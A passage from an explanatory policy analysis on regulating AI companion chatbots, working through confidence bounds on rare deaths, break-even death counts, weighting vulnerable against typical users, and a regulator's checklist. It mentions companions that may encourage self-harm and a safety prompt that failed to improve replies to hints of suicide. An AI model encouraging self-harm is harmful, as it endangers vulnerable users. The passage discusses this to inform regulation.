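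A trial with no deaths also would not rule out harm greater than the benefit. If none of *n* people die, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For 5,000 people, that is 60 deaths per 100,000. At 45,000 units per death, the expected loss could be as high as 27 units per user, compared with the typical user's benefit of 2 in the example.

A regulator can instead work out how many deaths would change the decision and judge whether that number is plausible. In the starting example, withdrawal produces a net benefit at five deaths a year. If the redesign prevents none of the deaths, the restriction becomes better than the redesign at two a year. The redesign could easily prevent none, because the safety prompt tested on simulated teenagers did not improve replies to hints of suicide. A redesign should therefore be judged separately on those replies.

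Coroners' records, chat logs and court cases can help show whether two or five is plausible. Counting cases isn't enough, because some people who die will have used a companion that played no part. A case-control study would compare companion use among people who died with use among similar people who did not. Researchers can also study more common events, such as hospital visits for self-harm, though a companion might affect those differently from deaths.

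The same arithmetic applies to deaths that a removal causes. One suicide among the people cut off would be a loss of 45,000 units, nearly five times the restriction's total gain in the starting example. A regulator who counts rare deaths on only one side of the calculation will get a biased result.

### Whether one group may pay for another's safety

In the second row of the table, withdrawal is worth +18,000. It prevents three or four deaths a year among vulnerable users (70% of five), but 95,000 other people each lose 1.7 units. Adding these together treats the typical users' losses as equivalent to 3.6 deaths, which assumes that enough small losses can outweigh a life. Societies constantly accept such exchanges, for instance by not setting every speed limit at 20 miles an hour, though many people would say that no number of mildly disappointed users could justify a single avoidable death.

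A milder view gives extra weight to people who are worse off. In the starting example, withdrawal breaks even only if a unit of well-being for a vulnerable user counts at least 7.3 times as much as one for a typical user. A regulator may or may not find that weight too high, but stating it lets others challenge the judgment.

Another approach is to look for measures that avoid the conflict. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) propose "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. The redesign in the starting example fits well, since both groups gain on average, but withdrawal does not. The restriction fits for most typical users, who notice nothing, but not for the 4,750 it affects by mistake, so it needs a quick and private way to appeal.

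Age also affects what a regulator may ask of people. An adult who understands the risks can reasonably object to losing a companion for the sake of strangers. Children are less able to judge those risks, and adults already limit children's choices to protect them. It is therefore easier to justify imposing a loss on minors, but the loss is no smaller and still counts in full in the calculation.

### A checklist

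1. Deal with emergencies first. If the companion is encouraging self-harm, fix those replies now and do the calculation afterwards.
2. Write down which capability causes which harm, over what period, and what would happen if nobody acted, including the chance that the company closes anyway.
3. Divide users into groups that the companion is likely to affect differently, and estimate the size of each.
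4. Find out where users would go, by tracking a sample, and whether the substitute is safer.
5. Work out all three options with a low and a high value for each unknown, and note which unknowns change the ranking.
6. Calculate how many deaths, caused or prevented, would reverse the decision, and check that number against coroners' and hospital records.
7. Measure the unknown that matters most with a randomised, staged change, starting with the measure that is easiest to undo.
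8. Identify who loses, and cut their losses with notice, data exports, referrals and a way to appeal.
9. Set a date for reviewing the results, and say in advance which ones would lead to a reversal.
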